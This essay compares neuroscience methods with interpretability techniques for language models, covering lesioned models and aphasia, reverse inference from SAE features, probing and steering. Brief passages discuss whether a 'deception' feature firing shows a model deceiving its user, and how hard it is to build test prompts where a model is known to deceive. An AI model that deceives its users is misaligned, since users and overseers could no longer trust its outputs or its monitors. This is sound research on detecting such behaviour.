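Researchers who compare damaged models with patients measure behaviour, and they can start from a dissociation that clinicians have known for well over a century. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand relatively well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but much of what they say makes little sense.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that targeted damage to language models reproduces both Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Wang and colleagues used OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 small feed-forward networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers trained copies of the models on transcripts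 from patients (313 samples of Broca's aphasia and 63 of Wernicke's) and ranked the experts, or groups of feed-forward neurons in OLMo, by how much they contributed to this training. They then replaced the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% with random values.

The study measured the damage with the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, that work as text. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above the cutoff. Damage to the top-ranked components lowered the score more than random damage of the same size did.

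This shows that the ranking picks out components that matter, but a single overall score can't show a dissociation. In OLMo, the "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions led to similarly low scores. In OLMoE, the "Wernicke" lesion did more harm, but that may only mean it was more severe. The battery has separate subtests for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. Comparing these under each lesion would have tested for a dissociation, but Wang and colleagues report only the total.

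Their evidence that the lesions caused different kinds of error is a set of answers to one question, "How are you today?" After the "Broca" lesion, OLMoE answered "Yes", and after the "Wernicke" lesion, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." A separate classifier assigned 80% to 95% of outputs to the intended type of aphasia, but those outputs came from the models trained on patients' transcripts, not from the lesioned models.

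Roll and colleagues set a stricter standard. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix at a time, in every layer of their five models, and collected 112,426 outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which symptoms each output showed. It also marked the symptoms in 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, with 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. All the symptoms appeared in the lesioned models' outputs, but at very different rates.

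| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic content | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the models, which rarely showed the groups of co-occurring symptoms that define types of aphasia. In a smaller set of texts that clinicians had annotated, 33 pairs of symptoms were at least modestly correlated in the human texts, but only three pairs were in the models' texts. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted the template of a classical aphasia type, compared with none of the 255 model texts.

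Both groups of researchers could be right about their own data, because a diagnostic label and a symptom profile give different information. Some label is always the closest match, even when it fits poorly, as the invented rates below illustrate.

| | Broken grammar | Senseless words | Repetition loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia type X | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Aphasia type Y | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Lesioned model | 12% | 8% | 70% |

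If we treat each row as a point in space, the lesioned model is about 81 percentage points from type X and 83 from type Y, so a researcher who had to choose a label would choose X. But the full profile makes it obvious that the model hardly shows X's main symptom, and that its own main symptom is rare in both types. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others, which agrees with the earlier reports of human-like types, but the differences from patients were much larger.

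Some of those differences may have little to do with damage. AphasiaBank contains transcribed speech, and written text has fewer ways to show difficulty finding a word. A fairer comparison would first subtract the symptoms that healthy speakers and intact models already show. The repetition loops also depend partly on how the model generates text. In the main experiments, it always generated the most probable next token, which encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues made the selection more random, the combinations of symptoms changed. Even so, they found systematic differences from human texts in all the main groups of symptoms.

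The same data contain better evidence of a dissociation within the models. Roll and colleagues compared damage to attention layers with damage to feed-forward layers in the same model, at the same depth and with the same share of weights removed. The two kinds of damage were about equally severe, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage. Feed-forward damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and to the forms of words.

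This contrast remained after matching the outputs for length or number of symptoms, so it isn't just a difference in severity. But it is small, with a distance between the two profiles, over all symptoms together, of 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the damage was complete. In a model with seven billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the contrast reappeared only when several layers were damaged at once. This may be because larger models have more alternative pathways.

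### Errors on the same pictures

A damaged model may make each kind of error as often as a patient does, but on different items. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore compared errors picture by picture. They had records of 88 patients naming the 175 pictures in a clinical test. They added random noise to the weights of LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, one layer at a time, and showed it the same pictures.

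When people name a picture, they first choose a word and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA builds its answer from pieces of written text and has no stage that handles sounds. The researchers therefore predicted that LLaVA's errors of meaning ("dog" for "cat") would occur on the same pictures as the patients' errors of meaning, but that errors of sound ("mat" for "cat") would not coincide in this way.

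The results for the patients and the model mostly agreed. Across the 175 pictures, their rank correlation was 0.32 for errors of meaning and between 0.35 and 0.50 for five other categories, including correct answers. It was only 0.11 for real words that sound like the target and 0.08 for neologisms, which are invented words unlike the target.

Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that people choose words and assemble sounds in separate stages. It would be an unusual double dissociation argument, because the "lesion" to the sound stage is that the model was designed without one.

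There are two reasons for caution. First, patients also produce nonwords that resemble the target ("sheeb" for "sheep"). These are errors of sound, yet the model made them on the same pictures as the patients did. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the same pictures are difficult for both, but that could also explain why the other categories matched. Second, the contrast between categories is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) and similar-sounding words (−0.04 to 0.26) overlap.

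In the same study, the patients' and the model's error profiles for a picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical proportions. But excluding failures to respond, the patients' and the model's most common errors on a picture never matched. The similarity was high mainly because the patients and the model tended to fail on the same pictures.

### Projecting a model's errors onto the brain

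*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* proposes using patients' brain scans as an outside standard for claims about models. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts, from a patient's mix of errors, how badly a stroke damaged each of 24 brain regions. They then used it to predict a brain lesion from the errors LLaVA made under each of about 2,000 noise settings.

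To check each predicted lesion, they compared it with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with those of five random patients. The prediction matched the similar patients' lesions better in 67% of settings for picture naming and 68% for sentence completion, compared with 50% expected by chance. The predicted lesions fell in brain regions linked to meaning for models that made many errors of meaning, and in regions linked to speech for models that made many errors of sound.

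This is weak evidence about the model's organisation, because the prediction depends only on the mix of errors. If someone invented a plausible mix, the statistical model would still assign it a lesion like those of patients with similar errors. The paper acknowledges that the split between meaning and sound may come from the patient data. A useful control would repeat the procedure with invented error profiles to see whether LLaVA's profiles do any better.

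### Requirements for a sound test

None of these studies ran the complete test on a language model, but together they provide most of what it requires. Hanna and colleagues have already identified candidate circuits for formal and functional tasks. A researcher could separately ablate the connections found only in the formal circuits and those found only in the functional circuits, measuring performance on both kinds of task each time. Both measurements are necessary because an ablation might impair the other kind of task just as much as the one it is expected to impair.

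The two ablations should also be about equally severe, and removing the same number of components in each doesn't guarantee this. For example, Hanna and colleagues suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues' "language network" included a few neurons with extremely large activations, and removing those would severely impair a model on any task. As with a single deficit, it is better to match the ablations by the loss on ordinary text, or to match the outputs as Roll and colleagues did.

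The tasks being compared need matching too. In Hanna and colleagues' models, accuracy was at least 86% on the formal tasks but ranged from 42% to 99% on box tracking. Moderate damage may not show up on a task that the model performs almost perfectly, and accuracy has little room to fall on a task that it barely performs. Even tasks with equal accuracy may differ in how easily damage disrupts them, which is another reason to damage components in graded steps.

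The researcher then has to test the interaction, which is whether the difference between the ablations depends on the task. Let $\Delta_{A1}$ be the drop on task 1 after ablation A, and so on. The interaction is

$$I = (\Delta_{A1} - \Delta_{A2}) - (\Delta_{B1} - \Delta_{B2}).$$

Testing each drop separately can be badly misleading. In this invented example, each drop has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

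| | Drop on task 1 | Drop on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation A | 6 | 4 |
| Ablation B | 4 | 6 |

The interaction is $2 - (-2) = 4$, and if the four errors are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{4 \times 2.5^2} = 5$, so the data are compatible with no dissociation. A careless report could still claim that A impairs only task 1 and B impairs only task 2, because a drop of 6 is 2.4 standard errors from zero and statistically significant, while a drop of 4 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero and is not. The double dissociation index is also positive, at 0.02, so it too needs a margin of error or a comparison with random ablations.

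A large interaction isn't sufficient to show a double dissociation either. If ablation A lowers task 1 by 40 points and task 2 by 10, while ablation B lowers both by 5, the interaction is 30. Yet B has no selective effect, so this is only a single dissociation, and the index is zero. The researcher should also check that A does more harm than B on task 1 and that B does more harm than A on task 2. This applies Shallice's comparison to ablations.

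These comparisons also have the advantage that they don't depend on how the researcher scores a task. Suppose one ablation lowers accuracy from 99% to 90% on task 1 and from 60% to 51% on task 2. Both drops are 9 points, but errors become ten times as common on task 1 and less than a quarter more common on task 2, so whether the ablation harmed the two tasks equally depends on the scale. When two ablations are compared on the same task, the more harmful one is the same on any scale that always gives better performance a higher score.

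Finally, the researcher should choose the components on one set of prompts and measure the drops on another. A search through thousands of components for those that affect task 1 more than task 2 will find some that do so by chance, and if the drops are measured on the same prompts, these chance differences will look like a dissociation. Saha and colleagues measured their ablations on 500 new trials per task. They also trained maps on shuffled answers, which show how large an index the search can produce by chance.

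## Reverse inference: from an active feature to a concept or mental state

Most of the experiments described so far disturb a system and measure what it can still do, but researchers also draw conclusions from activity alone. Suppose a brain region was active in many earlier studies of fear, and it is active again while a volunteer plays a card game. A researcher may conclude that the game frightened the volunteer. Similarly, someone who sees a feature labelled "deception" fire on a prompt may conclude that the model is deceiving its user. This is called reverse inference because the earlier studies started from a known mental process and measured the activity, while the researcher now reasons from the activity back to the process.

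### Broca's area and language

Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain imaging in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). In one study, volunteers could punish people who had cheated them in an economic game. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, a region that also responds to rewards, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. This is a fallacy as a deduction, because even if reward always activates the striatum, activity there doesn't prove that something is rewarding unless only reward can cause it.

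The inference can still provide evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how much. As in Davies's treatment of double dissociations, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio. For a mental process $X$ and activity $Z$, this ratio is the Bayes factor,

$$\frac{P(Z \mid X)}{P(Z \mid \neg X)}.$$

A typical imaging study estimates only how often a brain region is active when a mental process is under way. Inferring the process from the activity also depends on how often the region is active without the process, and on how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan.

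The test case was Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that neurologists have long associated with speech. Poldrack searched the BrainMap database for activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide. The database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
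| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is $0.191 / 0.085 \approx 2.3$. If the prior probability of language is 0.5, activity in the region raises it to 0.69. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence.

Even odds are also a generous starting point, because only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language. Of the 365 comparisons in which the region was active, 166 (45%) concerned language, so guessing "language" whenever this part of Broca's area was active would have been wrong more often than right.

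The evidence was also stronger for smaller regions, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. This is a reason to expect stronger evidence from a network's features than from brain regions, since a feature is a much finer unit than a layer or a patch of cortex.

### Does an active cingulate mean pain?

The best-known dispute over reverse inference concerns the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It is active in studies of pain, mental effort, conflict between responses and much else. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, tried to determine its function with Neurosynth, a database that automatically links the activation sites in 10,903 studies to the words those studies use. They examined eight points in the region and found that activity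 at seven was reliably associated with the word "pain". One was also associated with "conflict", and none with "executive" or "salience".

Yarkoni (2015), the creator of Neurosynth, objected in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* that the comparison used Z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association itself. For the same association, a word that appears in four times as many studies gets roughly twice the Z-score. Sample size can't explain the whole result, because "executive" appeared in more studies (531) than "pain" did (410). But when Yarkoni ranked words by the strength of the association, "pain" no longer came first at most points in the region. At one point, for example, "experiencing" scored 86%, "pain" 82% and "empathic" 81%.

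Yarkoni also thought that three groups of rival terms were far too few. He compared this to asking people whether they prefer green, fuchsia, orange or yellow, and concluding that green is the only colour they like. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had never meant to compare the sizes of the associations. Yarkoni answered in *Still not selective* that, if so, their definition of selectivity could not support the claim in their title.

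The 82% overstates the probability that an active cingulate indicates pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger themselves point out that Neurosynth calculates these figures as if every term had a prior probability of 50%. "Pain" appeared in 410 of the 10,903 studies, a little under 4%. A rise from 50% to 82% corresponds to a Bayes factor of $0.82/0.18 \approx 4.6$, which raises a prior of just under 4% to only about 15%.

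In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues arrived at a similar figure for one of the seven "pain-selective" points by reading the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that had reported activity within 8 millimetres of it. Only 12% were about pain, so a researcher who treated activity at this point as a sign of pain would have been wrong about seven times in eight. According to a later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, 19% of the studies were about attention, 12% about emotion, 12% about memory and 8% about language.

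The two sides disagree more about the meaning of "selective" than about the data. Yarkoni accepts that part of the region is active more often in studies of pain than in others, and had said so in 2011. A Bayes factor of 4.6 measures this association. The 12% probability also depends on how many pain studies scientists have chosen to run, so it would change if research funding changed, even if brains stayed the same. But interpreting a particular scan requires that probability, which the association alone can't provide.

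### Weak evidence or a fallacy

After 2006, some critics began to treat reverse inference as an error in itself. Poldrack (2013) regretted that peer reviewers had started to call it a "fallacy" and said he had only wanted researchers to measure how strong the inference is and to improve it.

*Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (Hutzler, 2014) defended a narrower form of the practice, in which the researcher takes the specific task into account. Knowing the task can rule out some other explanations for the activity. Suppose a region responds to pain, reward and conflict. If a task involves no reward or conflict, the region will seldom be active in that task without pain, so $P(Z \mid \neg X)$ is small and the Bayes factor is large. In a gambling task, the same activity would be very weak evidence of pain.

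The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed comparing two specific hypotheses. If $X$ and $X'$ are rival accounts of how people do a task, the comparison depends on the ratio $P(Z \mid X)/P(Z \mid X')$. Activity in a region that takes part in dozens of processes can still be evidence for one account over the other, if only one of them involves that region. But if people do the task in some third way, both accounts are wrong, and a high ratio shows only that $X$ predicts $Z$ better than $X'$ does.

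Machery's version is useful for features with psychological labels. A feature labelled "deception" may be highly selective in the ordinary sense, firing far more often on texts about deception than on recipes or weather reports. But a safety researcher usually wants to know whether the model is deceiving its user or merely processing text about deception. If the feature fires equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its activity is no evidence about which is happening.

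### How features get their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so researchers have to name them afterwards. They run the model on a large collection of text and pick out passages where a feature fires, usually including those where it fires most strongly. If the passages mention integrals, derivatives and algebra, the label will be something like "mathematics". One SAE can have 16,000 to 260,000 features or more, so researchers generally have a language model read the passages and write the labels. A language model often checks the labels too.

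A label made from the strongest activations describes what is true of texts when the feature fires strongly. It leaves open how often the feature fires weakly on unrelated texts, and how often it is silent when the concept is present. (Nor does it show that the network learned the concept, since features of networks with random weights can get plausible labels too.)

Both gaps can be large even for a feature that looks excellent. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of texts that contain a concept and on 0.2% of the others, and that the concept occurs in one text in 1,000. The counts in a million texts would be as follows.

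| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,598 | 997,402 | 1,000,000 |

The Bayes factor is $0.6/0.002 = 300$, more than a hundred times the factor for Broca's area. Yet when the feature fires, the probability that the concept is present is only $600/2{,}598$, or about 23%. The concept is so rare that even with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, false alarms outnumber correct firings.

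The strongest activations can hide this completely. Suppose the feature fires strongly on 30% of texts with the concept and on 0.005% of the others. It then fires strongly on 300 texts with the concept and about 50 without it, so 86% of the texts with strong firings contain the concept. If the concept becomes still more likely as the feature fires more strongly, the 15 strongest passages may well all contain it, and the label will look perfect. But counting only strong firings also halves the number of texts with the concept that the researcher catches, so 700 of the 1,000 are now missed, up from 400.

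### Testing the labels

Common automated tests are better at finding false alarms than missed cases. In a detection test, a language model uses the feature's label to try to distinguish texts on which the feature fired from random texts on which it didn't. False alarms lower the score if the firing texts include weak activations, but missed cases hardly affect it. In the example, only 4 in 10,000 silent texts contain the concept, so a random sample of ten will include such a text about 0.4% of the time.

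Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, addressed this by generating the missing texts. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages on which it fired, without any label, and asked for ten new passages like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. Blinded human judges rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it. So most of the failures are due to the features rather than to badly written passages.

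In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6% of the 1,347, and most features did well. There are two reasons to think the problem is larger. First, the researchers had excluded rare features and those that didn't fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of features in the SAEs of this size. Second, they tested each feature on texts like those it already fires on. If a "harmful requests" feature fires only on requests about explosives, the new passages will be about explosives too, and the feature can score 100% while missing every request about poison.

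Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of missed cases is absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" does not activate on texts where a more specific one such as "algebra" does.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to look for faults in automated labels. One expert found two features with an odd boundary between them. The first fired on words that start with "sta", including "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". The second fired only on "state". Each label fitted its feature's examples, and the expert noticed the problem only when reading the two sets of examples side by side.

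Three experts each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of one SAE. They each judged about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this method, 45% to 51% of features had labels that described them well. Nearly all the others, roughly 45% of the total, fired on passages with no coherent pattern, so no label could have been right.

These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the judgements with a reference set of 233 features, labelled by one of the researchers with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Fully automatic scoring, which applied fixed thresholds to the usual scores, recognised only 10% of the incoherent features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The reference set contains many borderline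 features, so the thresholds might do better on typical ones. Still, a good automated score is not enough to show that a feature means what its label suggests.

### Decodable and used

Even if a feature fires when the concept in its label is present and hardly ever otherwise, this shows only that the activations contain information about the concept. Probes have the same limit. If a probe can tell sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones, then a simple classifier can read the difference from the activations, but the rest of the network may use other information.

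Decoding from brain scans has the same limit, as Hu and colleagues' example of object categories showed. In 2018 Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues tested whether classifiers that could decode the category of an object a person was viewing could also predict how people categorise those objects. They could do so only for some brain regions, most clearly the front part of the lower temporal lobe. Even there, the link was correlational, because the experimenters could not remove the information and see what changed.

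Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing information about it from the network's activations. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for this called amnesic probing. They trained a probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and removed the direction the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until simple probes could no longer read the property, then had the model predict words from the altered activations. If removing these directions harms the predictions more than removing the same number of random directions, the model is probably using the property or something closely tied to it. How well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it affected the model's predictions.

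*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why this should be expected. Researchers often pick features to steer or ablate by how closely their activity tracks some behaviour. Suppose two activations are equal on every prompt tested, $h_1 = h_2$, and the network's output is $h_2$. Changing $h_1$ alone does nothing to the output, yet a probe that reads $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising $h_1$ by 1 will raise the output by 1. Testing more prompts won't reveal the mistake unless the two activations differ on some of them.

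The gradient of the output does reveal it. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the vector of activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the researcher makes to it, and $F$ is the model's score for the answer. The gradient $\nabla F$ gives the effect on the score of a tiny change in each activation. In the example it is 0 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$, so the attribution of a change to $h_1$ is 0, as it should be. In a real model, one backward pass per prompt is enough to calculate it.

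In four language models, the median attribution for features chosen by a standard statistical method was only 3% to 5% of the effect that the probe implied. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect of ablating a single feature in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

The probe did worse than a coin toss, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It read only the last token of each prompt, where many of the chosen features never fire, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this disadvantage but still overstated the effects overall.

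Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that the statistical method ranked first hardly changed this. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but it illustrates that a highly ranked feature can have little effect on the model's output.

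Gradients have limits of their own. They describe small changes, and when the researchers pushed features to five times their maximum activation, most of the predictions were off by more than half. Attribution also measures whether a feature matters for an answer, and says nothing about what the feature represents. To claim that a model used a concept, a researcher needs a label that holds up on new texts and an intervention that changes the output as the label predicts. (Steering can serve as such a check.)

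### Counting every firing

Brain imagers have never had good estimates of the quantities in Bayes' theorem. Poldrack had to rely on published comparisons sorted into coarse categories such as "language" and "attention", and suspected that the way studies are selected for such databases biases the results. In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) tried to do better by pooling the original scans from 30 studies, with 837 people and 196 experimental conditions, and training a decoder to predict which mental concepts a task involves. The decoder also worked on studies outside its training data. But they included only concepts that occurred in more than one study, so the concepts are mostly basic ones such as faces, places, digits and moving the left hand.

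A network researcher can run the model on every text in a corpus and record every firing of every feature. For the feature in the worked example, this gives 2,598 firings in a million texts. Reading a random 100 of them takes an afternoon and should turn up about 23 that contain the concept, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This directly estimates the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires, and the remaining passages show what else makes it fire. The sample has to be random because the 100 strongest firings would give a very different estimate.

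Estimating how often the feature misses the concept takes more work, because a researcher would have to read about 2,500 texts on which the feature is inactive to find one missed case. Searching for texts that contain the concept, or generating them as Tian and colleagues did, is easier but may yield only obvious examples.

The probability also depends heavily on how common the concept is, even if the firing rates stay the same, so it holds only for texts in which the concept is as common as it is in the corpus.

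| How common the concept is | Probability that it is present when the feature fires |
|---|---|
| 1 text in 2 | 99.7% |
| 1 text in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 text in 100,000 | 0.3% |

A feature can therefore seem nearly perfect on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, yet be nearly useless for detecting something rare. Researchers should report how often the feature fires on positive examples and how often it fires on negative ones, so that others can redo the calculation for their own setting. These rates may also change between settings, such as from web pages to conversations, in which case researchers need to measure them again.

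Poldrack suggested that sets of regions might be more selective than single ones, and the same could be true of features. If a second feature has a Bayes factor of 10 and its false alarms are unrelated to those of the first, the two factors multiply, and the second feature's firing raises the probability that the concept is present from 23% to 75%. If both features give false alarms on the same texts, the second adds no evidence. A researcher with a full record of firings can check whether the false alarms overlap.

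A researcher must decide which texts contain a concept before counting how often a feature fires on them. This is easy for watermelons, and a reader can usually tell whether a passage is about deception. But to measure how often a feature fires when the model itself is deceiving someone, the researcher first needs a set of prompts on which the model is known, from independent evidence, to be deceiving someone.

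## Steering compared with electrical stimulation of the brain

Researchers can activate a feature themselves by adding a direction to a model's activations. This may make the model write angrily even if the direction doesn't represent anger. Neuroscientists have long inferred what parts of the brain represent from the effects of stimulating them with small electrical currents, and that inference can fail in the same way.

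### What adding a direction can show

Steering replaces an activation vector $h$ with a shifted one:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. Let $F$ be the model's score for some behaviour B. The gradient of $F$ determines the effect of a small step, as with the attributions of Guo and colleagues. The score rises if later layers are sensitive to $v$ with the right sign, even if activity along $v$ never changes on ordinary prompts.

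Suppose $F = h_1 + 3h_2$, and that on ordinary text $h_1$ varies between 0 and 10 while $h_2$ is always 0. Adding 1 to $h_2$ raises $F$ three times as much as adding 1 to $h_1$, yet all the variation in B on ordinary text comes from $h_1$. Steering along $h_2$ shows that increasing $h_2$ can cause B. To show that the model normally produces B this way, a researcher would also have to find that activity along $v$ varies with B on ordinary prompts, and that removing this variation removes B.

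### Stimulating face areas

In 2006 Seyed-Reza Afraz and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether noisy pictures showed a face or something else. During the task, the researchers passed small currents into the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Stimulating sites with face-selective neurons made the monkeys choose "face" more often, and the bias was stronger at more selective sites. Stimulating other sites had no such effect. But the monkeys could give only two answers, so they may have chosen "face" without seeing one.

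In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported on a patient with electrodes over two face-selective areas of the right temporal lobe. When they switched on the current, the patient told them that the faces of people in the room seemed to change shape, while other objects looked normal. Faces looked normal during sham stimulation and when the current went through nearby electrodes that were not face-selective. The patient could still name famous people in photographs, so the current changed how faces looked without clearly impairing recognition.

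Sebastian Moeller and colleagues tested a wider range of objects in 2017. Stimulating face areas in monkeys strongly distorted their perception of faces and left their perception of many other objects unchanged. But it also changed how they perceived some objects with a face-like shape, such as apples, and some abstract images, such as cartoon houses. Some of the affected objects did not activate the stimulated area when the monkeys saw them without stimulation. The area probably doesn't normally help monkeys perceive those objects, so an effect of stimulation can't by itself show what a region normally does.

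### A pathway that is normally dormant

Network researchers can avoid choosing an arbitrary strength by taking it from another prompt. In an interchange intervention along a single direction, they change the activation on prompt B to

$$h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v,$$

which gives it the same activity along $v$ as on prompt A. This seems to solve the problem with $h_2$, because a direction that never varies would receive a change of zero.

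*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that it doesn't. Its smallest example turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and then computes $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The output equals the input, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies but isn't connected to the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for input 5 exactly, even though the patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The two runs differ in the disconnected value $h_1$, and the patch uses that difference to change the dormant value $h_2$, which affects the output.

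Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Some heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Earlier work had found that a feed-forward layer between these two sets of heads contributes little. They still trained a direction in this layer that weakened the model's preference for the correct name when they patched in its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. They trained another direction in the residual stream.

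| What they patched | Average drop in the preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

The feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything later. Most of the first direction's effect depended on those dimensions. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, with the disconnected part defined there as whatever three important later heads could not read. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with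 random ones, they still found a direction in it that changed the model's answers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part can also make the check reject a faithful direction. In the small network, this removal turns the direction of $h_3$ into $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the output reaches 5 and $h_3$ passes. But the direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ then passes too, because the two directions are identical once their disconnected parts are removed. So the check can't identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial here, because rotating the hidden values would swap their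 roles.

The evidence from GPT-2 is therefore more important. Wu and colleagues point out that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that three components with this much influence would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall, where each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts and so may simply force one known answer.

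Wu and colleagues prefer to call these effects facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. Their measurements agree closely with the original ones, at 4% for the feed-forward layer and 70% for the residual stream. Whichever term is used, the failed patch of the whole feed-forward layer is good evidence that the layer doesn't normally carry the signal, even though a direction in it can change the model's preference.

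### Steering with labelled features

If a feature's label is right, turning the feature up should produce the concept in the label. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma models towards hundreds of concepts. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The benchmark combined these with a harmonic mean, so a response that repeats the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero overall.

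Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than simple baselines, such as the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. The success of prompting also shows that control has little to do with explanation, because a prompt can make a model write about anger without anyone learning where the model represents anger.

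SAEs did poorly partly because of how researchers had chosen the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and name features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of lightweight fine-tuning. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour are often not the ones that change it. A feature that fails to steer may have the wrong label, or it may detect a concept correctly but have little influence on what the model writes.

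### Injecting a concept and asking about it

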